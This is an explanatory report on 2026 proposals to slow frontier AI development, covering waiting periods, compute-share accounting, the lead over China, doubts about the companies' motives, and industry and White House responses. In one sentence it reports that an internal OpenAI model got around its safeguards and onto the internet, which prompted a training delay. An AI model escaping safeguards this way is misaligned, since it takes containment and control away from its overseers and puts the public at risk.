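The estimates for the longer period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The ranges around these medians are wide. In the same model, the six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, whereas a waiting period applies again to each new model.

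The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 km/h. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would lead from the start of rapid self-improvement to extremely powerful AI, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

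### Limiting the share of compute spent on capabilities

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how much of its computing power a company uses to make models more capable, without restricting individual models. The plan depends on a set of accounts, which a company would keep as follows.

The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used, who ran it and, where relevant, which model and data it involved. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that raise capabilities and those that don't, which are exempt. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities, so a company can't exempt capabilities work by giving it a safety purpose. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about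 30 randomly chosen exempt projects, and an outside auditor checks what it publishes.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company without pacing, the accounts look like this:

- research and development on capabilities: 64 per cent;
- serving customers in ways that also feed back into training: 2 per cent;
- other service to customers: 19 per cent;
- programs that watch for misuse: 4 per cent;
- other research: 4 per cent;
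- idle chips: 7 per cent.

The first two items make up the 66 per cent that counts as capabilities. With pacing, this share falls to 20 per cent, and the share for serving customers rises to 51 per cent. The company would therefore lose research speed but could earn money with many of the chips it took away from research. It would lose less by yielding, and the size of that loss mattered a great deal in the games of the previous section.

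A company that must limit the share of its compute used for capabilities can still increase its capabilities compute by buying more chips. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 per cent reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning project for the industry, its capabilities compute returns to its old level after about ten months. It would still be far below what it would have been without the limit, but a regulator that wanted a steady pace would have to keep lowering the permitted share or limit the absolute amount.

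Dean and Larsen also discuss a version that covers only frontier companies, which would spare start-ups the accounting. But an exempt company that still used 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities would need only 30 per cent as many chips as a covered company to match its capabilities compute. With 1 million chips, the covered company could use 200,000 for capabilities, while an exempt one with 350,000 could use 231,000. The list of covered companies would have to include some fairly far behind the frontier, or add new ones quickly as they grew.

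Applying an equal percentage to all the covered companies would preserve their ranking, since the company with the most chips would still have the most for research. It could be harsher on open-weight developers. These developers often have other firms run their models, so they may have few customers of their own to redirect chips to.

The plan would not bind Chinese companies unless their government adopted it. For American companies, Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial disclosures or regulation with real penalties. The same logs could verify a waiting period, because they would record which model ran each internal job. Lifland prefers compute limits of this kind to Amodei's capability thresholds, which require officials to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough while the science of assessing risk is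 still immature.

### The lead over China

The usual objection to all the American proposals is that China would catch up. Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. He would combine domestic rules with strict export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect American models against theft, and crack down on distillation.

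Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By Lifland's estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up at most 5 months of that lead, so the United States would probably stay ahead even if China did not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

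The lead is too short for the much longer slowdown that Lifland considers necessary. He expects that making very powerful AI safe will take many years, so he thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It should resume only if that fails, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The two men disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Rules for American companies might be enough if it needs a few months, but if it needs years, China has to be part of the agreement.

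In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not limit AI development, but the two governments would need a channel like it for any agreement that did.

### Incumbents and their motives

Critics also suspect that pacing would protect the companies that propose it. Besides Sacks's complaint about start-ups, they worry that slowing all the leaders equally would keep them in their current order, and that an antitrust safe harbour would let them discuss how fast to release new products. Collusion would be less likely if a regulator set the pace instead of the companies. It is harder to avoid preserving the current order, because a rule that also covers the followers helps keep them behind, while exempting them lets them catch up.

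Many people who worry about AI do not believe that the companies are sincere about slowing down. rahulxyz (2026) points out in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models within weeks of agreeing that the industry should slow down. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself to set an example. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after it announced the delay of its next model, so investors at least did not see the delay as a costly sacrifice.

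Anthropic's development has meanwhile sped up. The Straits Times reports that in November METR, which has been assessing the company's models and safety practices, found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic also said it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates its research. Its researchers were not idle, but even a company that stopped work for six weeks would, at twice its old speed, catch up with its old schedule in the next six.

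Amodei answers that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for safety, and that he doesn't ask anyone to rely on its goodwill. He thinks nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects can endanger the public. Doubts about Anthropic's motives are a strong reason not to rely on a 14-day experiment that it can end at any time. If somebody else writes the definitions, those doubts are a weaker objection to a law, which would bind Anthropic whatever its motives.

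### How the other companies and the White House responded

OpenAI has come closest to Anthropic's position. On the day of the September essay, its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in a post that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). That month OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models after an internal model had got around its safeguards and onto the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's delay followed in November, which looks a little like taking turns, although the companies had no assigned order and neither made its delay depend on the other's.

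On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit would hold back whoever reached it first and let everyone else catch up, but someone would have to measure the intelligence of AI systems. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman went through three proposals the industry had discussed with his staff, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree on one.

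According to Parekh, the heads of Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft also publicly agreed on the day of the September essay. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. It is unclear how strongly Google supports a speed limit. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei proposed one, Google DeepMind credited the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

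Meta is not on Parekh's list of companies that agreed. It later signed the White House Accord, as did xAI and Google, but the accord does not specify a pace of development. None of the three has announced a delay comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

President Trump called the September proposal a hoax. He endorsed outside auditing in an accord with the companies later that month, but has continued to resist binding rules. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything Democrats passed, and that they were unlikely to find enough Republican votes to override a veto.
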